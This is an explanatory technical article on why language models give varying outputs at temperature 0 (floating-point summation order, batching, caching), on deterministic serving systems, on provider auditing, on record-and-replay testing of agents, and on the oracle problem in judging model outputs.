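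Setting the temperature to 0 removes only the random sampling. If the model, prompt and data also stay the same, any remaining variation comes from the arithmetic and the serving system.

### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, which means a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent that places the decimal point. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because there is no room for the rest of 1253.4. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example, where `1e20` is a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

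```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20  =  0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)  =  0.1
```

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change any of the digits the computer stores for the huge number, so it is lost. In the second, the huge numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. The Lab also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Language models often use a number format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number after 1 that it can store is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order of addition can therefore change a result, using the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Starting from 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each is too small to change the total. Neither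 result matches the true sum, 1.0043.

### Why parallel hardware is usually not to blame

A graphics processor runs many cores at the same time. If each core added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, the order of additions would depend on small timing differences, and the same sum could differ on every run. For years this was the usual explanation for why models vary at temperature 0. Yuan and colleagues attribute the order of additions to thread scheduling. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post about the Lab's article of the same name, Willison (2025) admits having believed something similar.

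Thinking Machines Lab showed that this explanation is mostly wrong. Some kernels add results in order of arrival, but a language model's forward pass, which computes the logits from the tokens so far, typically uses none of them. Either one core computes a whole sum, or several cores compute fixed parts of it and the kernel combines the parts in a fixed order. When the Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical to the last bit. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would therefore produce exactly the same outputs.

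*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) supports this with tests of whole models. Two serving programs received requests one at a time, with temperature 0 and no reuse of earlier work, and every test was run twice. All 277,280 tokens and their probabilities were the same in both runs. But Pape and colleagues found an exception in a serving program called LMDeploy. When two tokens had exactly equal logits, it chose whichever one its parallel search happened to return.

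### One message on a busy server

A graphics processor works more efficiently on many messages at once, so the server's software usually groups waiting requests into a batch and computes the next token for all of them in one pass. Suppose the kettle message arrives at three in the morning with one other request, and the friend's copy arrives at noon with sixty.

At noon there are enough sums to keep all the cores busy, so each core can compute whole sums. At night that would leave many cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and add up their partial totals. With the BF16 numbers above, a single core that starts from 1 and adds the two small numbers one at a time gets 1. If one core holds the 1 and another adds the two small numbers together, the total is 1.0078. Real kernels often keep more digits until a sum is finished, which makes such differences smaller, but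 a model computes a huge number of sums for every token.

Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect with a single matrix multiplication. It computed one row alone and then the same row together with 2,047 others. The multiplication was deterministic, since each computation gave the same result every time, but it was not batch-invariant, since the two results for that row differed.

The number of tokens in the batch can also determine which of several kernels a serving program uses for an operation, as *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes. When a model is spread over several processors, the method for adding up their results can depend on how much data they exchange for the batch.

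The rounding differences then pass from layer to layer. Pape and colleagues compared the numbers at every layer boundary and found that small differences accumulated, with no single layer responsible. These differences slightly shift the final logits, which at temperature 0 changes the chosen token only if the top two are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The lead in the first run corresponds to a logit difference of about 0.125, which is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. For logits of that size, a single rounding step is enough to remove the lead.

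From then on, the customer's reply and the friend's are continuations of two different texts, and nothing pulls them back together.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much logits and probabilities shift before the texts diverge. They ran questions 50 times on four kinds of processor, varying the other questions run alongside them. The logits moved by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, but mid-range probabilities moved much more than those near 0% or 100%. This follows from the formula for turning logits into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, a small shift *δ* in the difference between their logits changes the probability *p* of the first by about *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*. A shift of 0.1 therefore moves a probability of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only about 0.1 points.

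### Chunked prompts and cached prefixes

Two identical requests can also produce different results when each runs alone. To produce a token, a model computes weighted sums over all the tokens before it, an operation called attention. The server caches intermediate results for those earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. It can also process a long prompt in chunks and reuse cached results when a new request begins with the same text as an old one, such as the shop's instructions to its chatbot.

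All of this can change how the sums are grouped. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that adds in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. It splits 80 cached tokens into three blocks and 48 new tokens into two. If all 128 tokens are new, it uses four blocks.

*Same Request, Different Answer* measured the effect on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. Each agent worked through 80 tasks with about ten requests per task, and the server handled one request at a time. Reusing cached prefixes changed what the agent wrote or did in 36% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the serving software. The researchers recorded how far the best token had been ahead when the first change occurred. These are the results for one small model whose weights had been compressed to about four bits each:

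| Lead of the best token, in logits | Tokens | Changed by the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 42 | 19 (45%) |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 (24%) |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 (8%) |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 (0.6%) |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 |

Nearly nine in ten tokens had a lead above 3, and none of those changed. But a single changed token can change what follows in the answer. The average rate of change in the table is about 0.7% per token, so if changes were independent, a 100-token answer would have roughly an even chance of containing at least one.

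Compressing the weights made the problem worse. Averaged over ten orderings of the tasks, the cache changed the answers to 37% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 83% with compressed weights. The main cause was the special arithmetic used for compressed weights. When the researchers converted the compressed weights back to a 16-bit format and used the ordinary kernels, the rate fell to 33%.

Restoring the cache to the same state before each run made the outputs repeat exactly. The server was therefore deterministic given its state, but in Freedman's terms that state is a hidden input, which a user can't see or send with the request.

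### How many answers change

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with up to 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. At token 103, where the answers give his birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same, but generation was slower.

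To see whether such differences affect correctness, Xin and colleagues sent the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to the same server 8 at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. For Qwen3-30B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the final answer on 16.

The scores hardly moved, because the changes went in both directions. Qwen3-30B got 93.71%, 93.93% and 94.01% at the three loads (1,236, 1,239 and 1,240 correct answers). The cache study found much the same on 500 of these problems. The text differed on 45% of them and 12 answers went from right to wrong or the reverse, but the number of correct answers differed by only six, which could easily be chance.

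Yuan and colleagues found larger effects when they ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answers to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. The other three models had standard deviations in accuracy of between 1.7 and 4.6 points. The variation on these problems almost disappeared with FP32, a format that uses twice as many bits as BF16.

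The standard deviation of 9.15 points is less surprising given that the test has only 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.33 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. For comparison, the share of heads in 30 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Reasoning models are also more prone to this variation than other models, because they write thousands of tokens before answering and often have two almost equally likely candidates for the next token.

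It isn't clear which batch sizes produce the least variation. Fu and colleagues saw more variation in token probabilities as batches grew from 2 to 16, while Yuan and colleagues saw less in batches of 32 than in batches of 8. The two studies used different models and set-ups, so a tester can't rely on either pattern elsewhere.

### Evaluation scores and the noise of sampling

Whether these effects matter for a score depends on what else makes the score uncertain. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that comes from a model answering the same question differently from the noise that comes from having picked these questions and not others. For a model with accuracy *p* on *N* questions, answering each once, the two together give a standard error of about

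√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

For a score of 94% on GSM8K, the standard error is 0.65 percentage points. Load changed Qwen3-30B's score by at most 0.3 points, less than half as much. Wang found that the standard error of the difference between two models on the same questions is usually about as large as that of a single score, so a 0.3-point lead would be weak evidence that one model is better, even on a perfectly repeatable server.

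Numerical differences are even harder to detect when evaluators sample at a higher temperature and average many attempts. Yuan and colleagues did this on AIME'24 with 64 attempts per problem, and the standard deviation of the average score was between 0.2 and 0.9 points across six set-ups using BF16. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) varied only the sampling seed, with 32 attempts per problem on the same test, and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points. The models were different, but sampling alone could plausibly explain most of the variation that Yuan and colleagues attribute to limited precision.

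Fu and colleagues argue that numerical shifts notably affect sampled text too, because they change the probabilities from which the software draws. This is true for a tester who fixes the seed and expects the same text, but for everyone else the effect is usually negligible. If a token's probability moves from 50% to 51%, the software picks it one extra time in a hundred, while random sampling already picks a different token about half the time.

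Differences between serving programs can be much larger. Pape and colleagues ran the same models in five serving programs and a reference implementation at temperature 0, and one model's GSM8K score ranged from 61.87% to 78.47%. Most of this gap came from Ollama's hidden defaults. Turning off the repetition penalty raised the model's score by 11.67 points, and removing an extra token raised it by 7.35 points in a separate test. Rounding had smaller effects, raising some scores and lowering others. For example, turning off prefix caching in Ollama raised the same model's score on 198 science questions by 3.54 points, or seven questions. Evaluators who report only the model's name and temperature therefore omit settings that can change scores more than rounding does.

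Numerical variation matters most when testers compare individual answers. Suppose the shop updates its software, reruns 1,319 old messages at temperature 0 and finds that 33 refunds have changed. The update may have caused the changes, but a busier server could also have caused them. Before blaming the update, the tester needs to know how many refunds change between runs without an update.

### Reproducing a failure

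Reproducing one bad answer is harder than getting a stable average. The logs may contain the prompt, the settings and even the seed, but they usually don't include the other requests in the batch or the contents of the cache. If the failure began with a near-tie, sending the prompt again may produce a good answer.

Faults in the serving system can go unnoticed in the same way. In August 2025, Anthropic deployed new code for selecting tokens, which exposed an old compiler bug. A fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

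A second, overlapping fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Once a customer's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so the customer could see repeated failures while an engineer using the same prompt saw none.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the drop in quality that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but removed the new code there as a precaution.

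## Making a model's runs repeatable

At temperature 0, most of the remaining variation arises because the server adds numbers in an order that depends on what else it is doing. An operator running an open model on their own machines could avoid this by handling one request at a time and caching nothing, but this would leave most of the graphics processors' capacity unused. Since September 2025, engineers have found ways to process requests in batches and still get bit-for-bit identical results. The first demonstration roughly doubled the running time, while a recent method adds 4% to 17% to the time per token.

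### Fixing the order of every sum

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. Operations that treat every number separately, such as replacing negative values with zero, give the same result in any batch, so the lab only needed to change the three that add numbers up: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

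Normalisation keeps the numbers that pass between layers at a similar scale. It divides each token's numbers by the square root of the mean of their squares, which takes one sum per token. The batch-invariant kernel always computes this sum on one core, even when a small batch leaves other cores idle. This adds little time because small batches are quick to process.

A matrix multiplication kernel divides the table of results into tiles and gives each tile to a core. A 1,024 by 1,024 table divided into 128 by 128 tiles occupies only 64 cores, and a large graphics processor has over a hundred. Ordinary software then splits the sums or switches to hardware instructions for smaller tiles, which may add in a different order. The Lab used one compiled configuration for every batch size and lost about 20% of the standard library's speed. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger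 gap on one multiplication from Llama-3.1-8B, where the Lab's kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, against 527 trillion for the standard library.

Attention is harder to make repeatable because its sums have to be split. When a model generates text, it processes one new token per request at each step, and that token's sums run over all the text before it. With a long text and few requests, a kernel that kept each sum on one core would be very slow. Kernels usually calculate how many pieces are needed to keep the cores busy and divide the text evenly, so a 1,000-token text split into four pieces has 250 tokens in each.

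The Lab's solution was to fix the size of the pieces and let their number vary. Suppose the server processes the 1,000th token of a text by itself in one run, and together with the rest of a 1,200-token prompt in another. With a piece size of 256, the borders come after tokens 256, 512 and 768 in both runs, and the last piece of the 1,000th token's sum always covers 232 tokens. Always using four pieces would not make the result repeatable, because the kernel would group that sum as four pieces of 250 in the first run. In the second run each piece would have 300 tokens, so the grouping would be 300, 300, 300 and 100.

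The server must then avoid cutting a prompt in the middle of a piece. SGLang, an open-source serving program, used to put as many tokens as would fit into each chunk. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts and a limit of 8,192 tokens per chunk. The first chunk would contain all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so the length of one customer's prompt determined where the server cut another's. SGLang's developers moved the cut to a multiple of the piece size, in this case 2,048 tokens.

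These changes make the logits repeatable, which is enough at temperature 0. At higher temperatures, the random draw has to be repeatable too. SGLang does this by adding noise to the logits and taking the highest total:

chosen token = the *i* with the largest *z<sub>i</sub>* + *T* *g<sub>i</sub>*,

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is the logit, *T* is the temperature and the *g<sub>i</sub>* are random numbers from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. This gives each token the same probability as the usual formula. A program generates the *g<sub>i</sub>* from a seed, so the same prompt and seed always produce the same choice.

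In the Lab's first demonstration, one graphics processor running Qwen3-8B produced 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with the normal kernels and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant ones, or 42 after the Lab improved the attention kernel. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang's 2025 version with its two faster attention kernels. The test ran 256 requests through the same model on one H200 processor, and the slowdown ranged from 24% to 46% depending on text length. LMSYS recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

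### Generating fast and checking afterwards

With batch-invariant kernels, one request that needs repeatable output slows down every request in its batch. Gond and colleagues measured this in SGLang. Ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh raised throughput to 931. When the eleventh needed repeatable output, all eleven had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second. Their system, LLM-42, reached 911 in the same situation.

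LLM-42 generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then checks them in passes of a fixed size. This works because most tokens are the same regardless of the batch, and most kernels always add numbers in the same order for a given batch size.

Suppose the refund chatbot has written "You", and LLM-42 has confirmed that token. The fast kernels continue with "will get half". The checker runs all four words through the model in one pass and computes its own choice after each. If it gets "will", "get" and "full", the system keeps "will get", replaces "half" with "full" and discards anything after it. If the checker agrees with all three words, the system keeps them and adds the checker's choice for the next one. Every pass therefore confirms at least one new token, so the system can't get stuck. The customer sees only confirmed tokens. The checker's cached results also replace those of the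 fast kernels, because small rounding differences left in the cache could change a later token.

Checking many tokens at once is efficient, but a single mismatch then wastes more work. With Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, LLM-42 recomputed 6.8% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46.4% when it checked 256. It therefore checks short stretches from several requests in the same pass, for example 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

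Even when every request needed determinism, LLM-42 had higher throughput than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and was 6% slower on the other. That advantage has probably shrunk, since Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast in a newer version of SGLang. LLM-42 also can't reuse cached results from one turn of a conversation in the next, a serious drawback for chatbots and agents.

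### Fixing the choice of kernel

Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once their parameters are fixed. With these kernels, the batch affects the result only by changing which kernels and parameters the software selects, such as the number of pieces to divide attention into.

Their system, Detent, traces every path through the selection software from the batch to a choice of kernel, and finds the smallest set of values that blocks all of them. It then replaces those values with constants, called pins. For the attention kernel on Llama-3.1-70B, the selection software has 8,076 values, and only three need to be pinned. Detent makes hidden state a constant, whereas Freedman made it an explicit input. A second program spends ten to twenty minutes finding the constants that give the fastest performance for the operator's expected traffic.

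Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per output token in tests of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100 processors, using both SGLang and vLLM (another open-source serving program). The two programs' built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time. The largest gaps came from servers that received requests faster than they could handle them, so queues kept growing. In the two reported cases where each system stayed within its own capacity, the built-in modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

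Detent is only this fast on the kind of traffic it was tuned for. In one test, it took 4.17 times as long on long documents with constants tuned for chat conversations as with constants tuned for those documents. The guarantee also depends on the kernels being batch-invariant, which Detent doesn't prove. Xin and colleagues checked the whole system with 26 tests that changed the batch, the request's position in it or the amount of cached text, and it passed them all.

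### A definition of determinism and a proof

All of these systems aim at the same output every time, but the circumstances they cover differ. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, therefore began with a definition. Let *W* stand for a fixed configuration, which includes the model's weights, the number formats and everything else in the software and hardware that can affect a value. For a request *r*, let view(*r*) be the sequence of outputs it receives, each consisting of a full set of logits and the chosen token. An engine is deterministic if, whenever two requests *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> have the same prompt and start with the same sampler state (which includes the seed), in any two runs under *W*,

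view(*r*<sub>1</sub>) ≤ view(*r*<sub>2</sub>) or view(*r*<sub>2</sub>) ≤ view(*r*<sub>1</sub>),

where ≤ means "is identical to the beginning of". One sequence may be shorter because that run stopped earlier. The logits must match in every bit, which is stricter than requiring the same text. The definition doesn't mention batches, chunks or caches, so an engine that meets it can vary all of them without any effect on the output.

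Qin and colleagues then tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two attention kernels called FlashAttention 3 and Triton. They changed the batch, cut the prompt into different chunks, compared generating a token with reading the same text as a prompt, and compared cached text with text processed afresh. These are the numbers of matching logits for Gemma3-4B, an open model from Google, on one H200:

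| Engine and attention kernel | Batch | Chunks | Generating or reading | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

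On Gemma, all four production configurations had mismatches in every category. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four matched everywhere, and the fourth, SGLang with Triton, failed almost all comparisons between generating and reading. One reason for the difference is that some of Gemma's attention covers only a window of recent tokens. FlashAttention 3 applies the window only if the longest text in the batch requires it, which changes how it divides up the sums. Qin and colleagues don't necessarily consider the mismatches bugs, because the modes may still do what their users need. But an operator can't assume that a mode that works for one model will work for another.

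Vosti, their own engine, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. Since tests can't cover every possible schedule, they also wrote a two-part proof. The first part shows that every result the engine caches equals what the model would compute from scratch for that exact text. Each step preserves this property, so it holds however long the engine runs. The proof requires the engine to compare the actual tokens before it reuses a cached result, because two different texts can have the same hash.

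The second part concerns the kernels. Qin and colleagues wrote an analyser that compares two calls to the same kernel, for example one with a full batch and one with a single token. It proves that both calls do the same operations in the same order for that token. Together, the two parts imply that the logits depend only on the request's own text.

The proof still assumes that the compiler and the graphics processor work as specified, and that the claims about kernels carry over correctly from one part of the proof to the other. It is about 65,000 lines long, for an engine of 14,000 lines, though a computer checks the engine's part in under a minute. Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but in a simulated agent workload it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the normal modes of both vLLM and SGLang. It runs on one graphics processor and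 doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights.

### Debugging, training and audit

The tester who reran 1,319 old messages after an update and found 33 changed refunds couldn't tell whether the update had caused them. On a deterministic server, refunds don't change between runs unless there is an update, so the update would have caused all 33. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode gave each of the 1,319 GSM8K problems the same text at three very different loads. An engineer can also reproduce a bad answer from the prompt, the settings and the seed, without knowing which other requests were in the batch.

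Repeatable logits also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them and a trainer makes the good ones more likely. Usually one program generates the answers and another recomputes their probabilities for training. The two programs round numbers differently, so the trainer's probabilities don't quite match those that produced the answers. In a run by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch made the model's scores collapse partway through training. Making both programs compute exactly the same probabilities prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction for the mismatch.

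Xin and colleagues compared two runs of a training recipe known to collapse. With normal kernels, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436, and the model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent, the reward rose to 0.843. LMSYS went further and made training itself repeatable, so that two runs with Qwen3-8B produced identical curves. A researcher who changes one setting can then be sure that it caused any difference between two runs.

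A third use is auditing. Suppose the shop pays a company to run a large open model, and suspects that the company is saving money by running a version compressed to four bits per weight. If an auditor has the same hardware and software as the company, and everything is deterministic, the auditor can rerun some requests and check whether the outputs match exactly. But companies use different processors and their own kernels, so auditors often need a method that tolerates rounding differences.

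In the *TOPLOC* (2025) method, the company sends each answer with a compact record of the largest values in the model's last hidden layer. The auditor recomputes these values and accepts the answer if the differences stay below set thresholds. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) argues that the thresholds are too loose to detect small changes such as compression. It also argues that the record shows only that the values fit the text, so a dishonest company could write any text and then compute a valid record for it.

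Their alternative uses the seeded noise described above. The company and the auditor agree on a seed, which leaves the company almost no freedom in choosing tokens. The auditor runs the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is faster than generating it, and adds the same noise. If the company's token is *c* and the auditor's own choice is *a*, the auditor calculates

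*δ* = (*z<sub>a</sub>* + *T* *g<sub>a</sub>*) − (*z<sub>c</sub>* + *T* *g<sub>c</sub>*).

This difference is zero when the two tokens are the same, as they were for over 98% of tokens from honest servers. Rounding occasionally produces a small difference, while a compressed model produces more and larger ones. With 300 tokens, a four-bit model's score was higher than an honest server's more than 99.9% of the time.

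The method is less sensitive when the auditor has to allow for several kinds of processor. In that case, it didn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the agreed 1.0 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The auditor also needs the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't use the method, but the company that owns the model can use it to look for faults in its own servers.

### Repeatable mistakes

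Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returns logits of zero would satisfy their definition. More realistically, a chatbot that wrongly refuses a refund for the broken kettle will refuse it every time it gets that message. This helps the engineer find the fault, but it doesn't help the customer.

A deterministic model can still be unpredictable. If a customer writes "it never worked" instead of "it has never worked", the model receives a new input and may give a different answer. Guaranteeing the same answer to the same message therefore covers little of what customers send.

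Repeatable runs can hide how close a model came to giving a different answer. Suppose the model gives "half" a probability of 51% and "full" 49%. On an ordinary server at temperature 0, the refund might change between runs, which would show the tester that the two options were close. A deterministic server would return "half" every time, so repeating the run would not reveal this. To find out how firm the answer is, the tester has to look at the probabilities, change the seed at a higher temperature or reword the message.

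Operators also have to keep the configuration fixed, which is called version pinning. Detent's outputs match only when the model, engine version, type and number of processors, and set of constants are the same. Operators need to rerun the tests after changing any of these, just as they do after changing the prompt.

### Models that someone else runs

Customers who use a model over the internet can't choose its kernels, and providers promise them little repeatability. On its *Advanced usage* page, OpenAI offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to customers who keep the seed and all other settings the same. Each reply includes a fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI changes the configuration of its servers. OpenAI says elsewhere that this may happen a few times a year, and that answers have a small chance of differing even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. But Microsoft,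 in its own documentation of these settings, calls such variation "currently not uncommon".

Even this limited control may be disappearing. According to a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, the company has marked the seed as deprecated in its older interface and doesn't offer it in the newer one. The documentation for LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, describes the seed for Google's models as best-effort and not guaranteed. Anthropic has warned developers that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic". According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting.

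Customers can often pin a dated version of a hosted model, which protects them from planned upgrades but not from faults in the serving software, such as the ones Anthropic had in 2025. The same open model can also behave quite differently depending on which company serves it. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of companies that serve Kimi K2, in which some reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version in how they called tools. A customer can watch for silent changes by sending the same prompts every day and checking whether the answers vary more than usual.

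Pinned versions also expire. Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. The retirement dates it lists don't apply to platforms run by its partners, so customers there have to check the partner's dates. Once a version is retired, a team still has its old test results but can't rerun a test on that version to investigate a result.

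### Recording an agent and replaying it

A customer who can't make a provider's answers repeatable can still store them. Storing them matters most for agents, because a failure may depend on a long sequence of model replies and tool results that is unlikely to occur again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that records an agent's run and turns it into a test.

To use Chronicle, a developer marks each place where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides what to do next. Chronicle saves the input and output every time a run reaches one. In a full replay, each marked place returns its recorded output, so the run repeats exactly without calling the model. The replay tests the ordinary code that connects the calls.

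To test a repair, the developer uses cut-point replay, in which some of the marked places run live with new code and the rest return their recorded outputs. In one incident in the study, the model used the order number as the refund amount, which would mean, for example, refunding €4,817 for order 4817. The first recorded output is the model's decision to call the refund tool with that amount. The test feeds this decision to the current version of the tool and checks whether the tool blocks the refund. The test should fail on the old code and pass once a programmer adds a limit.

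Chawla and Koul tried this on six incidents, including a trade for 1,000 shares when the customer had asked for about $1,000 worth. In all six, the test failed on the faulty tool, passed on the repaired one, and still passed after a harmless change. A simpler test that replayed every recorded output, including the tool's, gave the same result on every version because the tool's code never ran. Recording a call took 23 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

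These results show that the mechanism works, but they are weak evidence of how many real faults it would catch. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and checks themselves, each agent had only three steps, and a fixed program stood in for the model. With a real model, the output of any live call can vary between runs, so the test should check what the agent did and ignore its exact wording. Live tools also have real effects, so Chawla and Koul advise running destructive ones, such as a tool that deletes files, in a sandbox.

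A recording can also go out of date. If new code calls the model more or fewer times than the recorded run did, Chronicle reports an error and the developer has to record again. It doesn't detect a change in the order of the calls if their number stays the same. And if the developer rewrites the prompt, the recorded reply still answers the old one, so a replay can't show whether the new prompt is better.

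Each recording also tests only one input. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and their tests detected 51. None of the undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through, but 110 of them were impossible to detect with these recordings. For example, if the limit is €500 and the recorded refund is €4,817, the tool blocks the refund with either comparison. The developer has to write another test to find out what happens at exactly €500.

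## Judging an output when there is no answer key

A deterministic server can return the same reply to the kettle message a thousand times, but a tester still has to decide whether that reply is right. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) gave an early account of this difficulty, known as the oracle problem. An oracle is a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if finding the right answers is too hard in practice. Programs are often non-testable because people write them to get answers they don't already have.

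Open-ended text makes the problem worse. The refund code returns one number, but the chatbot could return any of thousands of acceptable paragraphs. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe correctness in such systems as often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that a range of answers can be correct. A test must accept that range and still reject a reply that promises the wrong amount. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, add that the requirements may be no more precise than "helpful" or "unbiased". Testers therefore usually check something narrower than whether the reply is right.

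### Exact checks and final states

If a tester prompts the chatbot to put the refund on its own line, an ordinary program can compare that line with the correct amount. A tester can also run code written by a model against a set of tests. These checks are precise and take little effort to run, but they need a definite right answer for every test and leave the rest of the reply unchecked. They can also pass a lucky guess, since a model that picks at random among three possible refunds is right a third of the time.

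Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, built an exact oracle for explaining another system's decisions, a task that usually lacks one. They used seven small worlds, such as a slippery 4 × 4 grid with holes, where the probability of every outcome is known. A model checker, a program that examines every state the world can reach, computed facts such as the best move from each square. Language models then answered questions about the same facts, and the tests favored hard cases. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests and a mid-size model 70%, while a model with a billion parameters did worse than random guessing. Gross and Spieker think the results indicate how far to trust these models where no exact oracle exists. That conclusion is less certain than the grading, because success on a small grid may not carry over to a setting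 such as a factory.

A tester can check the state an agent leaves behind. For example, the tester can set up a copy of a shop's database, let the agent deal with a customer, and compare the database with what it should then contain. Huo and colleagues note that the customer-service benchmark τ-bench and the computer-task benchmark OSWorld both assess the resulting state. This check lets the agent use any wording and any sequence of steps, and it catches an agent that announces a refund but never pays it.

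The check misses anything that doesn't change the database, such as a false promise or a look at another customer's address. It also needs a full list of acceptable end states. If a customer would be happy with either a refund or a new kettle, a test that accepts only a refund wrongly fails an agent that sends the kettle. Huo and colleagues argue that many failures are visible only in the trajectory, the record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results. Developers often inspect trajectories by hand when something goes wrong, but rarely turn what they find into automatic tests.

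### Properties and second systems

In property-based testing, the tester writes a condition that every output must meet, and a program generates many inputs to look for one whose output breaks it. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer for any individual input. For the refund chatbot, the conditions might be that the refund is never negative and never exceeds the price. A shop can also enforce such conditions while the chatbot is in use. A tester can run thousands of these tests overnight, but a chatbot that refuses every refund would pass them all.

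Differential testing compares systems built separately for the same job, as DeepXplore did with its networks. It catches any input on which they disagree, though someone then has to find out which system is wrong. It misses the errors they share. Suppose two models each give the wrong refund for a fraction *p* of messages, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Then

P(both wrong) = *p*<sup>2</sup> + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

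If two models are each wrong on 10% of messages and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of messages. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%. If they also give the same wrong refund whenever both are wrong, comparing their answers misses 55% of each model's errors, up from 10% with independent errors.

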